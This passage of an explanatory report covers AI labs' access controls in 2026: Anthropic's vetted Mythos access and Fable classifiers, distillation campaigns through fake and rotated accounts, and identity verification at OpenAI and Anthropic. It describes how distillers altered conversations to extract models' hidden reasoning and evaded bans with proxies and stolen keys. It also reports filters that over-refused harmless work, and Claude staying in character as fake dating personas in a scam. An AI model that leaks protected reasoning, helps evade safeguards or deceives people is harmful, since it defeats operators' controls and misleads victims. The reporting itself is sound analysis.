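Limiting access to 200 organisations helps keep attackers out because a lab can vet them far more carefully than it can vet everyone with a credit card. But each organisation has many employees and passwords, and outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Anthropic chose partners largely by how much harm an attack on their software could do, which doesn't show how well they guard their accounts. For the June expansion, it therefore required new partners to meet its security standards before getting access.

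### Who has to wait

The launch partners include some of the world's richest technology companies, and early access could make them richer. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a better model helps them compete with companies that don't have it. Fixes to shared software such as Windows or Firefox protect everyone who uses it, which is the usual defence of early access, but partners can also use Mythos for their own benefit. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which benefited the bank and its customer but not other banks.

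Schneier and Lie worried more about software that none of the selected organisations makes, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Mythos is probably less capable with these programs than with popular browsers. An attacker with expertise in them could compensate for that, while the cardiologists and control engineers who might help defend them had no access. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give access to academic researchers and specialists as well as large vendors.

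Anthropic's June expansion partly achieved this, and in August the company added an indirect route. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a specific output, such as a suggested patch. The customer never writes a prompt, so they can't ask for an exploit. Business customers on an Enterprise plan could also scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security.

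This is a clever compromise, and probably the best answer for a small organisation with its own developers. It is less useful to a water utility that runs a supplier's software and has to wait for the supplier to fix it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access by June.

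The objection that a private company is picking winners is harder to answer. Anthropic consulted the US government, and its criterion of how many people an attack would affect seems sensible. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. But in the meantime Anthropic decided whose software was critical enough, and people who depend on other software had no say. Government involvement took some of the choice away from Anthropic without making it more representative. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it at first.

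### OpenAI's broader approach

OpenAI emphasised this difference in April 2026, when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. It planned to open its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with stricter identity checks for stronger capabilities. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

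OpenAI still limited initial access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and it expected the checks to take time. It differed from Anthropic mainly over what should qualify someone for access. Anthropic considered how important an organisation's software was, whereas OpenAI considered whether applicants could show who they were and that their work was defensive. OpenAI's rule is fairer to a skilled independent researcher, but admitting thousands of people gives impostors more chances to get in.

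Neither company published a comparison of how many attacks each approach prevented. The models also differed in ability, so the same openness might have been riskier with Mythos. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach with its October programme, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 gave most customers a model of the class that Anthropic had withheld in April, with classifiers to catch risky requests. Only vetted users got access to Mythos 5, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since, apart from a suspension that the US government ordered in June.

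A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access. It then described Fable's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Distinguishing the strength of the safeguards from their precision makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Anthropic had wanted filters that could stop attackers without hindering defenders. It released strong filters that also blocked a great deal of harmless work, which it said was a tradeoff for releasing the model quickly.

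Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the filters and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably gets past them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted form of the model at the same price as Fable 5.2, so a customer can't pay extra for looser restrictions. Mythos access doesn't remove every restriction either. For example, a biologist who joins the life sciences programme gets help with professional research, but the model's other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay in place.

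### What happens to a flagged request

A developer using a Claude app might ask Fable 5.2 to write a working exploit for a flaw in their own web server. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so even an attached document could trigger them.

Anthropic has described how such a check works on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the text. This keeps costs down because the second model, which is more expensive to run, checks only a fraction of the traffic.

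What follows depends on the subject:

| Subject of the request | What answers it, as of November 2026 | API charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits, malware and other attack tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or drug design | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Nothing; Anthropic blocks the request | Yes |

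In this case, the app sends the developer's request to Opus 4.8, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the developer switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that switching back may trigger the same filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation.

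Opus has its own filters and may also refuse the request. The developer can then reword it or, if the work is defensive, apply for the Cyber Verification Program.

An API customer gets a refusal by default. It arrives as a successful response that includes the reason for stopping, so software that only checks for error codes could miss it. Developers can set the API to try another model automatically. If they do, later messages in that conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for repeated, predictable refusals.

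In June Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any output. By September it was charging for those in the categories marked in the table. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that people who try to get round the filters send many requests, and charging makes this more expensive. Anthropic chose categories where it measured few false alarms, but a biologist whose harmless question sets off the filter still has to pay for the refusal.

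At launch, when one of Fable's safeguards detected work on frontier language models, it limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the fallback visible. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the category altogether. He has a point, since Anthropic's documentation describes the category as covering help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, so its purpose seems to be more to protect the business than to prevent attacks.

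### How the restrictions narrowed

Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions falling back did not reassure security professionals. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the filters. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows that independent testers also had trouble, with a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so a score on it would have revealed little about Fable.

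Biology users were affected most because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Users could now expect help with things like lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

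Anthropic later described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios shortened this to "medical or biology questions", which obscures the fact that researchers benefited less. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus because, according to Anthropic, honest and dangerous research can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

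Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1 in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the earlier Fable 5 safeguards. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for vulnerabilities, rather than from better detection. Anthropic still redirected requests for exploit writing, penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and scans of compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

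The restriction on compiled programs makes sense if Anthropic wants to favour the owners of software. A company normally has the source code of its own software, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. But a hospital that wants to check a device before buying it often has only the compiled version too.

Both percentages come from Anthropic and measure change from a starting point that it hasn't published. An 85% cut would leave six of every 100 harmless medical questions blocked if the original filter blocked 40, and 13 or 14 if it blocked 90. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It acknowledged that these filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, so some customers with harmless security work may do better with the weaker model.

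Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep narrowing the filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. But better filters alone won't be enough for professional penetration testers and drug designers as long as Anthropic treats their ordinary work as dual-use. As of November 2026, they need to apply for vetted access to use the full model.

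## Why do labs want to know who is behind an API account?

Labs want to know who is behind an API account mostly so they can recognize people and companies they have already refused to serve when they return under another name. Opening an account takes little more than an email address and a payment card, so a lab that bans one customer often can't tell whether a new customer is the same person.

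The labs' official explanations are short. Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was introducing its check because a few developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions compliance, security and eligibility for the service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists preventing abuse, enforcing policies and meeting legal obligations, but doesn't name the obligations.

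Observers have inferred further motives. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected the checks to help OpenAI block developers in hostile countries, tie each developer to one client organisation, enforce rate limits better, protect its models from theft, and put a real name to dangerous requests that get past the filters. Gülen also suspected that preventing theft was a motive. Anthropic has since confirmed two of these motives for its own checks. According to its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger an identity check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. The points about rate limits and client organisations are still Forrester's guesses.

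### Distillation

Copying a model takes millions of its answers, and a single account requesting that many would stand out. Companies that want to copy Claude therefore use proxy services, which resell access to American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a proxy service opens thousands of accounts, both with Anthropic and on cloud platforms, and divides the requests among them. The service mixes in requests from unrelated customers and replaces accounts as Anthropic bans them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some services also use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account.

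Each account in a coordinated campaign can look ordinary. In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an honest developer might easily exceed in a morning. The requests may look ordinary too. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

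Anthropic has published these figures for individual companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
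| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The first three companies used about 24,000 accounts in total. The later figures are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's July total works out to over 860,000 exchanges a day, about half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba was active for the full three months. The exchanges also served different purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' questions to Claude, while Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's 151 million partly overlaps with the count in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added.

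All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. Anthropic says it identified them from evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

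Others have described similar campaigns. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International alleged that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". These reports aren't fully independent, since Anthropic shares technical evidence with other labs and the authorities. Still, large-scale distillation through fake accounts seems very likely to be real, though nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's totals.

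Lawsuits are a poor substitute for controlling access. The Institute for Law & AI notes that trade-secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, whereas anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. The legal case would be different if distillers obtained the full hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic's September report describes several companies doing this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began by early July and targeted the protected reasoning of OpenAI's own models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

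An identity check would make fake accounts more expensive. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. But a distiller with a stolen API key is using a real customer's account, and that customer may have passed every check. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need accounts. And MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it.

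### Fable 5.1's rule for new accounts

Anthropic has also tried to make the accounts less useful to distillers. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the reasoning in readable text by altering the earlier part of the conversation.

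With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic stopped new customers from doing this. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule covered API accounts created on or after 31 August, including those on cloud platforms. If such an account alters the conversation, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let Claude continue without the earlier reasoning. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. Some honest new customers also had to change their software, for example if it shortened long conversations to save money.

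Under the rule, an account's age served as a rough substitute for knowing its owner. That would have made older accounts more valuable to resellers, and Anthropic closed this gap in November by applying the rule to every API account that uses Fable 5.2. On that model, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use that reasoning. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller therefore can't simply open a new one and continue from the same reasoning.

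In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" fell by a factor of 10 to 100, so the collection of ordinary answers may have fallen much less. Anthropic said false alarms were below 0.1% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026). The defences limit access to Claude's reasoning whoever the customer is, so the drop is only weak evidence that identity checks work.

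### Coming back after a ban

The owner of a banned account can open another. Just Security reports that, within hours, new accounts replaced those Anthropic had banned. Alibaba first used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group it had in reserve.

Scammers can do the same on a smaller scale. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio got access to Claude through resellers and what Anthropic calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations". Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges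 that Anthropic sampled.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign. One network approached American men by replying to their posts about golf. No sensible filter would block a friendly message about golf, so the lab has to work out what the account is for and then ban it. The ban achieves little if the scammers can open another account for free.

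Anthropic likewise wrote that safeguarding dual-use biology material would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". It found that research groups connected to hostile states were routinely evading its access controls, partly through resellers.

OpenAI's organisation verification makes it harder for banned users to return. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, and a network that wanted 20,000 verified organisations at once would need 20,000 people's documents. A criminal could still buy or borrow documents, but would have to do so again after each ban. The limit doesn't affect models that an unverified account can use. Anthropic's help page mentions no similar limit.

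Linking bans to people also makes mistakes more serious. A wrongly banned developer can now open another account, but if the lab has a record of their passport, they will have to win an appeal. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* expects that Anthropic may struggle to defend the fairness of its appeals process to many users.

### Location and ownership

Labs limit their services to certain countries, partly because US sanctions forbid American companies to deal with some foreign people, businesses and governments. Anthropic goes further than the law requires by refusing to sell Claude in China, citing national security.

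In September 2025 Anthropic extended the restriction from where customers are to who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. For example, Anthropic won't serve a Singapore software firm if a Beijing company owns it through a Cayman Islands company. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the policy the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major US AI company.

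OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they had been selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to the Chinese military, but the listing didn't make the sales illegal. OpenAI said it prohibits direct access from China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services from permitted countries, 蕃新聞 reported. But in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

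An IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, is weak evidence of location because it shows only the last connection a request passed through. Alibaba used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary households' connections. Moonshot relayed its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A payment card isn't much better evidence, because a thief or reseller can use somebody else's. Even a card in the customer's own name doesn't show who owns the business.

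Identity documents solve only part of this problem. A Singapore citizen who works for a Chinese company's local subsidiary has a genuine Singapore passport, and the subsidiary has a genuine registration number. Anthropic's published requirements for organisations include a legal name, address and registration number, but not the organisation's owners. To apply the 50% rule, someone must trace ownership through company registers, perhaps in several countries, which could be very difficult with a shell company like MiniMax's.

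### Agents that act on outside systems

An AI agent can log in to websites, run programs and change files, so it can harm people who have never dealt with the lab or its customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this reason on its help page about verification. Forrester came closest to giving it when it interpreted Anthropic's checks as a sign that the company believes AI agents carry out "high-risk, high-value transactions", like those for which banks and hospitals already require strong proof of identity.

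The September report suggests that the concern is justified. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated attacks instead of just answering questions. In one, a criminal probably affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used AI agents for nearly all the work and collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from the systems of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A victim might see only the address of a rented server, but the lab can link the agent's activity to an account and, if it has verified the account holder's identity, give investigators a name.

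The name on an account will sometimes be the wrong one. Criminals in the same group stole an AI API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so an identity record would have led investigators to that victim. If an attacker uses a product built on the API, the lab has the name of the product's developer, who may not know who the user is.

Knowing who is behind an account doesn't establish who was at fault. A user might give an agent a harmless task, and the agent might break into a system to complete it. The lab would know whom to contact, but someone would still have to decide how much responsibility lay with the user, the developer and the lab.

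### The comparison with banking

Banks must follow "know your customer" rules, which exist to prevent crimes such as money laundering. AI labs have copied the first step, checking identity, more closely than the rest.

| | US banks | AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they check | Customers in general, when they open an account | Some customers, for certain models or after warning signs |
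| Ownership of a business | Usually anyone who owns 25% or more, and someone who controls it | Anthropic bars majority ownership from unsupported regions but doesn't list owners among the details it asks for |
| Suspicious activity | Must report it to the government, usually within 30 days, and may not tell the customer | Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate" |
| Records | Generally kept for five years | Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days |

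The 30-day period, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, is long enough to investigate a recent incident but too short to reconstruct a year-long scam.

Uniform rules matter at least as much as the individual checks. Someone turned away by one bank will face similar questions at the next, but a customer who dislikes Anthropic's checks can try another lab or, as Forrester notes, run a model on their own computer. Distillers already choose between labs this way. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, whose protections it considered weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. This cooperation may help them recognise the same proxy network, but it doesn't oblige them to apply the same checks.

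There are good reasons not to apply all of the banks' reporting rules to AI labs. A bank's report mostly concerns payments, while a lab's could include a company's source code or someone's questions about an illness. Labs would also have to judge intent from text, and the ban on telling customers they have been reported would make it hard for an innocent person to correct a mistake. But without some duty to report, each lab decides for itself which customers' misuse to disclose to the authorities.

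## What does an organisation go through to be verified?

An organisation may have to prove that it exists and that a real person is behind it before it can use every model and feature in OpenAI's API. Someone photographs a passport or similar document, sometimes takes a selfie, and waits for a decision. One developer finished in under a minute, but OpenAI refused others and would neither explain nor reverse its decision. Anthropic asks for much the same evidence but allows more attempts.

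### OpenAI's two checks

As of 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check. Customers may need one or both, depending on the product. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check.

For the business check, a company gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records and its registered or operating address. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person submitting them is authorised to act for the company. It may then compare the answers with business registers or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". OpenAI doesn't explain what the screening involves, so a company can't be sure of passing even if its documents are in order.

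For the identity check, one person needs an original, physical government document, such as a passport, driving licence, national identity card or residence permit. It must be in date, come from a country that OpenAI supports, and show the person's full name, date of birth and portrait. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences, presumably because images are easier to edit than physical ID.

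OpenAI has used an outside company, Persona, for this step. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, an April 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a description of how selfie checks typically work. The software compares the details on the document with official databases and with other information from the user. It then looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person and compares the face with the portrait on the document.

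Approval for one product or organisation doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Some programmes, such as those for security work, require a separate application with more evidence.

### What an unverified account can't do

OpenAI's help page doesn't list the models that require verification, so developers have to look in the technical documentation or wait for an error message. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026 developers might need to verify before they could get summaries of its latest models' reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Image generation* had a similar notice for the GPT Image models, which make and edit pictures. Verification also controls access to some text models. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a forum thread from April 2026, Chenchaohsun complained that an unverified organisation couldn't call certain advanced models at all.

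Earlier in the thread, an OpenAI employee had said that some advanced models might become available more broadly over time without verification. If so, verification is also a stage in the release, since verified organisations get a model before others do.

The rules in April 2025 depended partly on how much a customer had spent. According to a user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, unverified accounts on usage tiers 1 to 3 couldn't use o3 or o4-mini, which were then new reasoning models. Unverified accounts on tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but without reasoning summaries. OpenAI's support team later explained, in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, that OpenAI exempted certain "trust groups" from verification, mostly organisations on the top two tiers with mature accounts and good billing records.

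Unverified customers also couldn't stream o3, whatever their tier. With streaming, the API sends an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. In the thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a developer showed that o3 answered an ordinary request but returned an error for a streaming one. Another thread, *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, describes the same restriction on the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. This matters little for a program that processes invoices overnight, but someone using a chat product would see nothing until the whole answer was ready.

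Limiting the summaries makes sense as a defence against distillation. The streaming rule is harder to explain, but it may exist so that OpenAI can check a complete answer before sending any of it. The clearest evidence for the rule is from 2025, so it may no longer apply to OpenAI's current models.

The requirement can also apply to people who have never written software for the API. Make, a company whose customers build automated agents, told those using OpenAI reasoning models to verify with OpenAI by 24 November, apparently in 2025, or their agents would stop running. They could instead switch to an older model such as GPT-4o. Customers who used Make's own AI provider rather than their own OpenAI account could switch to GPT-5, seemingly because Make's relationship with OpenAI met the requirement for them.

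### From one document every 90 days to one organisation per person

In April 2025, OpenAI set a 90-day limit on reusing an identity document and warned that not every organisation would qualify (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). By 10 August 2026, it had changed the limit to one account or organisation per individual. Anyone who tries to exceed this limit may have their access blocked.

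The new rule applies its limit to each person instead of each ID, and the limit doesn't reset after a waiting period. In 2025 a developer who had verified a personal account couldn't also verify a business account. OpenAI's support team told the developer to try another ID or wait 90 days, but neither would help under the new rule.

The new limit makes it harder for a banned customer to return, but also creates problems for honest companies. Many businesses keep separate accounts for writing software, testing it and running it for customers. A developer in *Organization Verification failed after identity verification* complained that even the 90-day rule seemed to require three different people for this setup. A company could instead use separate projects within one OpenAI organisation, though this may not isolate its live product as well as its security team would like.

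If the founder of a small firm has already used their passport to verify a personal account, somebody else has to verify the company. One user in the same thread made his wife an administrator, and she verified the organisation with her own ID. Another invited a colleague who had never gone through the process. These were probably legitimate businesses, but a fraudster could recruit people in the same way. An identity check establishes that someone connected to the account was willing to show a document, but not that this person controls the account or will use it. OpenAI's business check addresses this better when it asks for proof of authority.

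Verification doesn't always last. One company in the thread had used OpenAI's image model for months when it suddenly lost access, had to verify again and failed. In 2026 OpenAI also asked some users of Daybreak, its programme for security work, to reapply after what it admitted was its own error, and didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

### When OpenAI says no

OpenAI lists several common reasons for failure. The document may be expired, blurry or damaged, the selfie may not match the document's photo, or the company's details may differ from its official records. The organisation may also be ineligible, or there may be a technical fault. Applicants often can't tell which of these happened, because OpenAI won't give further details about a decision. It also won't override a decision manually. Some applicants can retry or appeal, and OpenAI tells them so in the rejection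 notice. Those who fail keep the access they already had.

Developers' complaints on the forum show how verification can go wrong, but not how often, since people who pass have little reason to post. One developer who passed wrote in *New GPT Image Model in the API* that the check was only slightly more invasive than showing ID in a shop.

Chenchaohsun, a solo developer, submitted a Taiwanese identity card and failed verification immediately. Chenchaohsun suspected this was because the card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English, but couldn't confirm it. Chenchaohsun had a passport with the name in English ready, but OpenAI's staff said they had no way to allow a second attempt. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, ryanlldridge described photographing an ID displayed on a screen without knowing that this was against the rules. The support team accepted that it was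 an honest mistake but couldn't offer a retry either.

In that second case, the employee suggested creating a new organisation or account and trying again. This is strange advice, because the company's help page warns that multiple attempts may lead to a block. The lockout also does little to stop a determined fraudster, who can open a new account too, and an honest company that does so may lose its settings and payment history.

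A company can also fail verification because two employees each do part of it. *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch* describes a case in which a staff member started the process and the company's authorised representative then scanned their own ID. The company says that the faces didn't match and that afterwards none of the organisation's owners, including the representative, could restart the check.

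After Persona checks an organisation's documents, OpenAI makes its own decision about access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) wrote that Persona had confirmed his documents on 8 August 2025 but OpenAI still refused him access. The check proved only that his documents were genuine, though he argued that it proved he was legitimate. OpenAI's support team had explained in the earlier thread that an organisation could trip an "integrity flag" and fail even with a valid ID. OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse Mike L, or it may have made a mistake, but it gave no reason, so he had no way to challenge the decision.

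OpenAI has an understandable motive for saying little about why a check failed. A fraudster who learns exactly what was wrong with a fake document can make a better one, and unlimited retries would let them test each version. But this doesn't justify stopping someone who photographed the wrong thing from trying again with a different document. OpenAI was more flexible in 2025, when its support team said it could make manual exceptions in rare cases. In one dispute that summer, the team looked up the organisation of a developer who had complained repeatedly, and replied that OpenAI had approved it as of 11 August.

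### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic published its help page on identity verification in mid-April 2026. That version covered only individuals, and Anthropic estimated that the process would take under five minutes. The company later added a check for organisations, also through Persona.

| | OpenAI, as of November 2026 | Anthropic, after it added organisations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When customers may have to verify | Before using certain products, models, features or programmes | When using certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for safety and compliance |
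| Business details | Legal name and address; registration or tax number if requested | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Personal evidence | Physical government ID; possibly a selfie | Physical government ID; possibly a live selfie |
| After a failed attempt | A retry or appeal only if the notice offers one | Several attempts, then a help form |

Anthropic's approach to retries seems better. The company says most failures are caused by problems like poor lighting, which people can fix by taking another photo or using a different document. Under this approach, Chenchaohsun could have tried the passport. Someone who runs out of attempts can ask staff to review the case.

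Anthropic can still ban users after they pass verification. In April, it listed possible reasons, including being under 18 or having created the account in an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team. Between January and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 2,200 appeals a day, with roughly one in ten succeeding. The figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many people failed an identity check or how many of those failures were mistakes.

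### The July privacy policy

Many people first heard about Anthropic's checks in June 2026, when news outlets noticed a change to its privacy policy. The timing caused some confusion because the US government had just ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that the company might want to verify people to bring the models back.

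The government's order can't have caused Anthropic's identity checks, which began two months earlier, although Anthropic could still have found them useful afterwards. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported on the checks in April, when Anthropic announced them. The new privacy policy probably came before the order too. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published it on 8 June, the day before it released Fable 5, to take effect on 8 July. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar dated the update to 17 June, which would put it after the order, but also called it "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", as The State of AI reported. The earlier date fits better with the policy taking effect exactly a month later.

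Shihipar said the change concerned a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Verification would give these users a way to appeal instead of losing access. This may well be how Anthropic intended to use the policy in June, but the policy more broadly lets it ask for identification "in certain circumstances", and the help page also mentions routine checks and access to particular capabilities.

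Anthropic has a separate process for verifying organisations and can ask them for a registration number and an employee's passport. The State of AI therefore goes too far in describing business and API customers as exempt from the verification requirement. They are exempt from the new consumer privacy terms, which apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy*.

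### Age checks and other providers

Age checks are a separate process, although Anthropic's privacy policy mentions age and identity in the same sentence. Claude's consumer service is for adults only. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic disables an account if it detects signs that the user may be under 18, and the user can get it back by proving their age through a different company, Yoti. A business buying API access wouldn't normally encounter this check. OpenAI's organisation verification doesn't cover age.

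Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, may not have the same rules as OpenAI or Anthropic. In August 2025 one customer, Mike L, said OpenAI was the only major AI provider he knew of that demanded government ID. That was out of date by April 2026, because Anthropic had introduced checks too. Cloud customers may also face a different process for the same model. When a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud asked in 2025 how to verify for o3, another developer pointed them to Microsoft's own access form because the customer had never signed up with OpenAI.

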